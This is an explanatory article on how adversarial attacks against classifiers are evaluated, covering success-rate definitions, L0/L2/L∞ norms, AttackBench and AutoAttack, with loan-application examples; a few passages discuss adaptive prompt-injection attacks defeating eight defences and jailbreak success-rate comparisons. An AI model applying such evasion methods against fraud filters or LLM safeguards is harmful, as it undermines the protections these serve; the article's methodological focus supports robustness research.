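# Metrics for judging adversarial examples: success rate, perturbation size, feature coherence and query cost

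## Adversarial examples and what makes one better than another

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model misclassifies it, though the model classified the original correctly. Most of the early work used photographs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) changed a classifier's answer from "whale" to "turtle" by slightly altering the pixels of one picture. Text, sound, network traffic and the rows of a bank's loan table can be altered in the same way. Researchers build adversarial examples to learn how someone might get past a fraud filter or a malware detector, and to find out how fragile a model is. They usually judge the method, called an attack, by how often it succeeds, how much it changes the input, and how many times it queries the model.

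Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The examples were surprising partly because classifiers cope fairly well with ordinary noise. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. A carefully chosen change roughly a sixteenth of that size left none correctly classified, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

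### The definition, and an assumption inside it

Write f for the model, x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, meaning the difference between the altered input and the original. Then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x) = y,  f(x + δ) ≠ y,  and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation on an agreed measure, and ε is the budget, the largest size the attack may use. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. If a model can only approve or refuse, the two kinds of attack are equivalent.

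Papers use the term "adversarial" more loosely than the formula implies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the model's output on the perturbed input with its output on the original, not with the true label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an input can be adversarial in their sense even when the model's decision makes perfect sense to a person. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call every image their methods produce adversarial, whether or not it fools the classifier. These choices affect any success rate because they determine what counts as a success.

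The formula also assumes that y is still the right answer for the altered input. Attack software normally relies on the budget to ensure this instead of checking it. That is reasonable for photographs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, which means a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. In tabular data, changing a single feature can make the assumption false. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". A model that now refuses the applicant is probably right to do so.

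### Most damage within a budget, or least change that works

Attack designers set themselves one of two problems. *AttackBench* (2024), which covers attacks on image models, calls them fixed-budget and minimum-norm. A fixed-budget attack solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. A minimum-norm attack solves

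minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tables, use the words "bounded" and "unbounded" for the same pair.

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks call for different metrics. Making a smaller change than ε allows doesn't improve a fixed-budget attack's score, so the attack usually uses the full allowance, and it may still fail. The natural metric is the share of inputs on which it succeeds at a stated ε. A minimum-norm attack can keep searching until it succeeds, so its success rate tends towards 100% and the distance is more informative. Ranking both kinds of attack by either metric alone favours the kind designed for that metric.

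### L0, L2 and L∞

Most papers use one of three measures of perturbation size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines L0 as the number of features that differ between the original and the adversarial example, L2 as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them, and L∞ as the largest change to any single feature.

Two features are enough to show how far they can disagree. Suppose a model looks at features u and v, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves an application when 3u + 4v is at least 5. An applicant with u = 0.5 and v = 0.75 scores 4.5 and falls short by 0.5. Each of these changes closes the gap exactly:

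| Change to u | Change to v | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 0.0714 | 0.0714 | 2 | 0.101 | 0.071 |

Changing v alone is the smallest change under L0, the uneven pair is smallest under L2, and the even pair is smallest under L∞. The smallest change therefore depends on the norm. These changes are easy to compare because u and v share a scale, but tabular data can mix features such as income in euros and a ratio between 0 and 1, which makes comparison harder. Even for images, Carlini and Wagner don't choose a best metric, because they argue that none perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

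### What the attacker can see, and the attacks themselves

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks by the type of output available. Score-based attacks use the model's probabilities, such as a "38% chance of approval" shown on a lender's website, while decision-based attacks use only the label, such as "refused". Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. For instance, the attacker might have the training data but not the weights.

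A query is one input that the attacker submits to the model to see its output. A query-based attack refines its example by querying the attacked model repeatedly, whereas a transfer attack develops its example on a different model.

These are the attacks that come up most often:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x + ε · sign(gradient). It takes one gradient calculation.
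- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each step so that it stays within ε of the original.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points per image and found very similar losses each time, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.
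- DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as if it were flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that disappears once the model gives the wrong label, and it searches for the smallest weight that still succeeds.
- The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues uses labels only. It starts from an input that already gets the wrong label, such as random pixels, and wanders towards the original, dropping any step that would restore the right one.
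- HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, also needs only labels. At the boundary it submits a batch of small random variations, estimates the gradient's direction from the labels that come back, takes a step, and then finds the boundary again by repeated halving.
- A transfer attack builds its example on a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls, and then submits it to the attacked model.

FGSM, BIM and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit, while DeepFool, C&W, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that succeeds. On the two-feature model above, DeepFool would reach the uneven pair in one step, plus a 2% overshoot to cross the boundary. FGSM with ε set to 0.0714 would produce the even pair.

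Adversarial examples transfer because different models often make the same mistakes, though how often varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples built for one digit classifier on another, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the method to decision trees and other kinds of model. This matters for tabular data, where trees are common. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so FGSM and similar methods have no gradient to follow. An attacker can instead query the tree for labels or use the gradients of a surrogate model.

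### What a table row is made of

An image is a valid input if each pixel has an allowed value, regardless of the other pixels. Carlini and Wagner required each pixel to stay within its range, then rounded it to one of 256 levels. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

A row in a table is less uniform. Numerical features such as income take values on a scale, sometimes with limits. An age, for example, might have to be a whole number between 0 and 120. Categorical features such as marital status or type of employment take one of a few named values. Some features are fixed, either because nobody can change them (date of birth, blood group) or because changing them would take an attacker too much money or effort, and attacks usually leave those columns out of the search. Others are dependent, meaning the rest of the row determines them. Dyrmishi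 and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attack that changes each column separately will break such a sum almost every time, unless it includes the sum as a constraint.

Most models need categories converted to numbers, usually by label encoding or one-hot encoding. Label encoding gives each category a number, such as employed 0, self-employed 1, unemployed 2. This adds an artificial order and spacing, so that "unemployed" is twice as far from "employed" as "self-employed" is. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in exactly one column, so employed becomes (1, 0, 0) and unemployed becomes (0, 0, 1). All categories are then equally far apart, but a single change of category alters two columns and counts as 2 under L0. Gradient attacks can also easily produce vectors that match no category. For example,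 FGSM with a budget of 0.1 could turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which corresponds to no employment status.

### Attackers and defenders want different things from the numbers

An attacker wants a particular result without anyone noticing or spending much money. Attackers rarely have full access to the model, and each query may cost money or attract attention. An adversarial example is useless if a clerk or an automatic check rejects it, however small its perturbation.

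Defenders use the same attacks to measure robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a model's robustness at a given input as the size of the smallest change that flips its label. They divide this by the size of the input and average the results over the data to get one figure for the model. However, an attack can only show that a model is weak. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.1, the nearest one is at most 0.1 away and could be much closer. Carlini and Wagner say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound needs a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

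A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image they tried against it. Weak attacks also overstate robustness when it is measured by perturbation size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' attack, DeepFool, needed perturbations about a fifth as large as FGSM's, so a defender who relied on FGSM would have estimated those networks' robustness at about five times the DeepFool figure. Because defenders want to measure the worst case, they often prefer white-box attacks that no outsider could carry out, as He and colleagues do for tables.

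The worst case depends on which perturbations are allowed. Mądry and colleagues start with a set of allowed perturbations, meant to capture what the adversary can do, and train the model to withstand all of them. For images, they use an L∞ limit and acknowledge that fuller notions of similarity remain to be worked out. For tabular data, someone has to decide whether to allow perturbations that produce impossible rows.

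### One loan applicant, two altered rows

Suppose an applicant has a monthly income of 4,000 and monthly debt payments of 1,600. The lender's table also includes the debt-to-income ratio, 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.40. Assume the model is right to refuse the loan. An attacker tries two changes, and each flips the decision to approval.

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
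| Monthly debt payments | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.381 |
| Features changed (L0) | | 1 | 2 |

The example depends on the applicant still earning 4,000 in reality, because an honest applicant would submit the same row as version B after a pay rise, and approving that person might be the right decision.

A is at least as good as B by the usual measures. Both succeed, but A changes one feature, while B changes two. Both have an L∞ distance of 200, and B's L2 distance in raw units exceeds A's by less than a millionth. An attack that minimizes the change would select A.

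But 1,600 divided by 4,200 is 0.381, and A's row still has 0.40, an inconsistency that a one-line check would catch. B passes that check because it changes more, but it might fail others. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a human or automated inspector may flag an income that is out of line with employment status or declared expenses.

Whether A is possible depends on how the lender's system gets the ratio. If applicants or brokers supply it, they can submit A, and it may get through if nobody recomputes the ratio. If the lender calculates the ratio from the other two columns, no application can produce A, so counting it as a success in a robustness test records a weakness that applicants cannot exploit.

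## Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack reaches its goal. Papers differ in which inputs they include in the denominator and what they count as reaching the goal, so the same experiment can produce different rates.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 rows in a test set. An attack makes the model misclassify 450 of those 900 and does not alter the 100 rows the model already misclassified.

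| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on correctly classified rows | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | (900 − 450) / 1,000 | 45% |
| Error under attack | (100 + 450) / 1,000 | 55% |

Some papers also call the last figure a success rate. *ASP* (2018), which describes a fast way to generate adversarial images, defines attack success rate as one minus the model's accuracy, which would be 55% here. *AttackBench* also divides by the whole test set and treats robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. Under that definition, the model's ordinary mistakes count as successes with zero perturbation, so the rate is 10% before the attack changes anything. *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets* (2019), however, doesn't count errors the model makes without an attack.

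The denominator can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model classifies only 600 of the 1,000 rows correctly, and the attack flips 200 of them. Its success rate is 33%, so the second model looks harder to attack than the first, but its robust accuracy is 40%, against 45% for the first. Readers can convert between the two if the paper also gives clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs), because

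robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on correctly classified rows).

Studies of tabular data may also count a changed prediction as a success only if the altered row satisfies the data's rules. This would exclude version A of the loan application whenever the lender calculates the ratio itself.

### Which wrong answers count

The goal used to define success has to match what the attacker wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of malware detection, where making a malicious program look benign matters but making a benign one look malicious may be uninteresting. Similarly, an attacker targeting a fraud detector wants fraudulent transactions to pass as legitimate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent and the model catches 40 of them. If the attack gets 30 of those 40 past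 the model, its success rate is 75%. Dividing by all 1,000 transactions would give 3%.

Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so in theory the untargeted rate is at least as high. But Carlini and colleagues point out that in practice, targeting each wrong label in turn can work better than a single untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, so the two can find different adversarial examples. A paper therefore needs to state both the attack's goal and which outputs counted as a success.

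*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) counts any change of prediction as a success, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, and divides by the total number of samples. This rate can mislead when the model has only two classes, because changing a wrong prediction corrects it. Suppose the attack on the first model also changes its prediction on 80 of the 100 rows it had misclassified. The rate of changed predictions rises from 45% to 53%, but the model's error rate under attack falls from 55% to 47%.

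### From one budget to a curve

A success rate also depends on how much the attack may change the input. *ASP* reports nearly equal rates for BIM (99.0%) and DeepFool (98.9%), but BIM's total change to the pixels was four times as large. Using a fixed perturbation budget makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't show what would happen at a slightly larger or smaller budget.

Researchers usually plot the success rate, or the robust accuracy, against the budget ε. A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per input to produce the whole curve. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found for input x. The value of d(x) is 0 if the model was already wrong and infinity if the attack failed. A fixed-budget attack needs either a run at each budget or a search for the smallest budget that works on each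 input.

Carlini and colleagues use these curves to catch broken attacks. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the success rate shouldn't fall as ε grows. With no limit, it should reach 100%, because the attack could replace the input with one from another class. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attack turn any image plain grey. No model can do better than guessing on such images, so a paper that reports higher accuracy at that budget used a faulty attack.

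*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) tested FGSM and iterative attacks on an image classifier, with perturbation budgets from 1 to 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale. As the budget grew, the iterative attacks soon reached 100% success, but FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the starting point, which is a poor guide over a long distance, so the drop doesn't mean the model was more robust to larger perturbations.

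A paper with room for only one number can reasonably report the median of d(x), the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports medians beside model accuracy, separately for targeted and untargeted attacks. But the median doesn't reflect how far the harder half of the inputs lie from the boundary, and it doesn't exist if the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the inputs.

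### Weak attacks and robust models

A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak, as with defensive distillation. Carlini and colleagues released their guide after a series of published defences were found to have flawed evaluations. One common cause was gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Decision trees lack useful gradients even without a defence, so PGD run directly on a tree would probably fail on nearly every row even if the tree were easy to fool.

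One test for masking is to run an attack that uses no gradients. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, so if the gradient-free attack succeeds more often, something is wrong with the gradient-based one. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of iterations to check whether the success rate still rises, and they warn against relying on FGSM alone. Above all, they want the attacker to know how the defence works and adapt to it, because the default settings of existing attacks suit existing defences. The same problem arises in tests of language models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI models offered as online services, cites a study by Zhan and colleagues of eight defences against instructions hidden in the text that a model reads. Attacks adapted to each defence got past all eight,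 with success rates above 50%.

Different attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose a model classifies 900 inputs correctly, and attacks X and Y each succeed on 300 of them, with 100 in common. Each attack has a success rate of 33%, but together they succeed on 500 inputs, or 56%. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluations of a defence count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

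AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, made this routine for images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adversarial Frontiers* as a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one, called Square, tries random square patches and needs only the model's scores. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image models by their accuracy after AutoAttack at a standard budget, such as an L∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This gave researchers a common test that was much harder to pass than FGSM. However, the test uses only one budget, and AutoAttack can't measure how far its result is from the worst case.

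### AttackBench and its 2026 successor

The worst case is unknown, so *AttackBench* estimates it by pooling attacks. It runs 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 models. It also runs a smaller selection on four models for ImageNet, a larger photo collection. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, including both forward passes (which compute an output) and backward passes (which compute a gradient). The benchmark keeps the smallest successful perturbation each attack found, even if the attack would have returned a larger one found later. For fixed-budget attacks, it searches for the smallest budget that works on each image, so the results can be compared with those of minimum-norm attacks.

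For each image, the benchmark then takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These distances form the curve of an imaginary best attack, and each real attack gets an optimality score by comparison with it:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, A is the area under the robust accuracy curve up to ε₀ for the attack being scored, and A* is the same area for the best attack. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.5, A = 0.25 and A* = 0.15, the score is 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%. The benchmark ranks attacks by their average score over models.

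Attacks with nearly the same success rate can be very far apart on this score. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with success measured at an unlimited budget:

| Attack | Norm | Success rate | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | L0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| PGD-L0 | L0 | 100% | 66.7% |
| DDN | L2 | 100% | 92.9% |
| Fast gradient method (one step) | L2 | 97.6% | 37.9% |
| BIM, as implemented in the ART library | L2 | 95.7% | 22.6% |

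Implementation mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% under L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) with the original code and about 26% with ART's. ART's version restarted five times by default instead of once and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. A defender who tested only with ART's version could have overestimated a model's robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up on the benchmark, warns against trusting off-the-shelf attacks without checking them.

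Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttackBench, combine attacks. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries where they most improve optimality, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations using 17 image models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. At 12,000 passes, the combinations equalled or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. The advantage shrinks at the standard perturbation limits that AutoAttack was built for. Under L2, the combinations left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did, but under L∞ AutoAttack left it 0.2 points lower.

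When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack over a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places on the L2 leaderboard. One model has 71.1% accuracy at the standard L2 budget of 0.5 and another has 58.9%, but the second is more robust at larger budgets and slightly more robust over the whole range. Such reversals were rarer under L∞, where only one pair of models swapped places above the standard budget.

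They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. This removes the need to pick one ε, but the ranking depends on which models are in the pool and gives large perturbations as much weight as small ones. They advise choosing the part of the curve that matters for the use, so a bank that worries only about small changes to an application would look at the left end. Their attacks are all gradient-based, so they don't claim to accurately evaluate models with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts, which would include decision trees.

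### The selection effect

Papers often report the average perturbation size alongside the success rate. This average usually covers only successful attacks, because a failed attack produces no adversarial example to measure. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this explicit by reporting a "conditional average distortion" beside the probability of success. Reported without the success rate, the average can make a better attack look worse.

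Take the 900 correctly classified rows again. Attack 1 breaks 100 easy rows at a mean distance of 0.1. Attack 2 breaks the same 100 rows at the same distance, plus 400 harder ones at 0.3. Its average is

(100 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.3) / 500 = 0.26.

Attack 2 looks more than twice as clumsy as Attack 1, although it does everything Attack 1 does. If every row in a group needs exactly that group's distance, the full comparison is:

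| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows broken | 100 | 500 |
| Mean distance, all successes | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Mean distance, rows both attacks broke | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Success rate at ε = 0.1 | 11% | 11% |
| Success rate at ε = 0.3 | 11% | 56% |

Comparing the attacks only on rows that both broke corrects the misleading comparison. But it also excludes the 400 harder rows, which are the reason to prefer Attack 2, so the success rates need to be reported too. If two attacks break mostly different rows, there may be too few in common to compare.

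A curve avoids both problems because a failed row counts as a failure at every budget. The median over all 900 rows also avoids them. It is 0.3 for Attack 2 and undefined for Attack 1, which succeeds on fewer than half the rows.

The same bias affects any other quality averaged over successes, such as the number of features changed or how unusual the altered row looks. It also rewards stopping the search early. Attack 2's designer could cut the average from 0.26 to 0.10 by stopping the search at 0.1, but the attack would lose four-fifths of its successes.

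### When rates from different studies can be compared

In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks on image models, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) argue that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attacks had the same query limit, the same allowed perturbation and the same kind of misclassification as their goal. For example, the success rate of an attack allowed 500 queries isn't comparable to that of one allowed 100,000.

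The fullest recent treatment of success rates comes from research on red teaming, in which testers try to make a language model misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and sets two conditions for comparing such estimates. The probabilities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its probability accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

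Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of that failure is a published comparison in which one method for getting a model to comply with harmful requests scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first method was given 392 responses per request and scored on the most promising one, while the second was given a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also asked one model the same plain requests 50 times each, with no special method, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

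When a classifier attack is restarted from several random starting points, a paper may count a row as broken if any run succeeds. That is the right count for a defender estimating the worst case, but it overstates the danger from an applicant who can apply only once and can't test the altered rows beforehand. Success rates from papers that count restarts differently therefore shouldn't be put in the same table.

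Measurement validity mostly concerns whoever decides that an attack succeeded. In red teaming this is often another language model, called a judge. If α is the true success probability, then on average

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures it accepts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate (α = 0.5) and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, yet reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. The judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Because equal accuracy can hide such differences, they want papers to report judge errors separately for each system and attack method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that a judge can match the correct overall rate and still be wrong about individual responses, because its errors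 cancel out. It also recommends reporting results from repeated complete runs, and treating differences as only descriptive without them. Sampling error also affects success rates for classifiers. A 50% success rate on 900 randomly chosen rows has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

A classifier's output needs no judge, because software can compare the two labels. But this comparison assumes that the original label is still correct after the edit, and a change of employment status can make it wrong. If the right answer had changed in a fifth of the 450 flips in the first example, only 360 would be real successes, and the success rate would be 40% instead of 50%. This error would inflate the success rate more for an attack that often edits employment status than for one that leaves it alone, even if both papers used the same model, budget and denominator.

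## Perturbation size and what people notice in images and text

Researchers who attack image models usually want changes that nobody would notice, but they often report a norm instead of testing whether people notice. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ norm by pointing out that 8-bit images round away changes smaller than one pixel step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because what people see also depends on how many pixels change. The rounding argument also doesn't cover today's budgets, such as 8/255, which is eight steps.

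The other reason for using norms is convenience. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that norms are easy to implement and to study mathematically, though some suit the purpose better than others. It searched MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for the closest pairs of different digits. Under L0, the closest pair was a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 of 784 pixels. Under L0, L1 and L2, digits from another class were closer to an image than a noisy copy of that image was. L∞ did better on these pairs, putting the 3 and the 7 at the maximum distance of 1. But a limit on L∞ still allows changes that are large under the other norms.

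### A large norm nobody notices, a small one everybody does

A norm can measure imperceptibility only if people overlook every change with a small norm and notice every change with a large one. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that neither condition holds.

Large changes that people overlook are easy to make. A photograph moved one pixel to the right looks the same, but each pixel now has its neighbour's old value. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed that such shifts and slight rotations fool image classifiers. Sharif and colleagues measured two of these examples, small pictures of a dog and a horse. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of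 1. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the standard one for pictures of this size, could not produce either example.

To test the other direction, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the model. The two altered sets had the same or nearly the same norm. These are the shares of answers that matched the original label:

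| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited each digit image by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. People were nearly as confident about these images as about the unedited ones (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), which suggests they saw a clear picture of a different digit.

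The budgets for the colour photographs were large. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, though they might also stop some attacks from working. They argue that the norm wasn't what kept earlier adversarial examples inconspicuous, not that those examples were visible. The experiment measured whether people still recognised the object, which they can do even when they notice that the picture is speckled.

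### When the right answer changes and the model's does not

If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, but a standard robustness test counts it as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. They are the reverse of the usual kind, because the model's output stays the same, f(x + δ) = f(x), although the true label has changed.

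The automated attack searches the data for the nearest image of a different digit, after trying small rotations and shifts to line it up with the original. It then moves the original towards that image, up to the perturbation limit. For L0, it also removes unnecessary changes. One of the researchers made further examples by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

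| Attack | Share of digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The last row is less surprising given that a budget of 0.4 lets a black pixel rise to 0.4 and a white one fall to 0.6, which leaves very little of the original drawing. But researchers had been competing to make models robust at this budget. One model was mathematically proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of digits under any change of that size. The proof was sound, but keeping the original label is wrong when the change makes people see a different digit. On the 100 automated examples, the model's labels matched people's new ones 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%), and on the 50 made by hand, 12%.

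Defended models agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. On images where people judged that the L0 attack had changed the label, an undefended network agreed with them 80% of the time, while a network designed to withstand L0 changes agreed 38% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the size of the smallest change that alters the true label differs from image to image. If the defender's ε is below that size, larger changes that leave the true label intact can still fool the model, and if ε is above it, the defender is training the model to ignore changes that alter the label.

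A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. A perfect distance would always place images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Given a labelled example of each class, anyone who had this distance could classify every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

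Their experiments cover only digits, the only dataset on which models could withstand large perturbations at the time. For photographs they give examples, such as replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work in which a 16/255 change made a cat look like a shower curtain. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers large perturbations that leave the label unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to them.

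### How SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS work

Three measures often appear beside or instead of a norm. Each compares the altered image with the original.

Structural similarity (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small windows of the two images. For each window it takes the average brightness μ, the variance σ² (a measure of contrast) and the covariance σxy, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. These combine into

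SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

Suppose a window has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring the constants in the SSIM formula, brightening every pixel by 0.05 gives a score of 0.995, while adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.889. The two changes have the same L2 size, but only the noise disturbs the pattern. The same noise would lower the score further in a smoother window, which makes sense because speckles stand out more against a clear sky than in grass.

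Sharif and colleagues' L2 experiment gives some support to SSIM. They started one set of images from versions with high SSIM and the other from versions with low SSIM, all at an L2 distance of 6. People recognised 89% of the first set and 57% of the second. But SSIM compares windows at the same position, so even slight movement can lower the score sharply. The slightly rotated horse scored 0.36 against its original. A portrait of Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the same portrait with some uniform noise (0.87).

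CIEDE2000 measures colour difference, one pixel at a time. It first converts each pixel from red, green and blue to Lab, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Equal distances in Lab correspond roughly to equal differences for the eye. It then works out how far the two colours differ in lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue, and divides each difference by a factor that depends on the colours, because people are less sensitive to some differences than others. The result is

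ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)],

where the S terms are those factors and R corrects a distortion among the blues.

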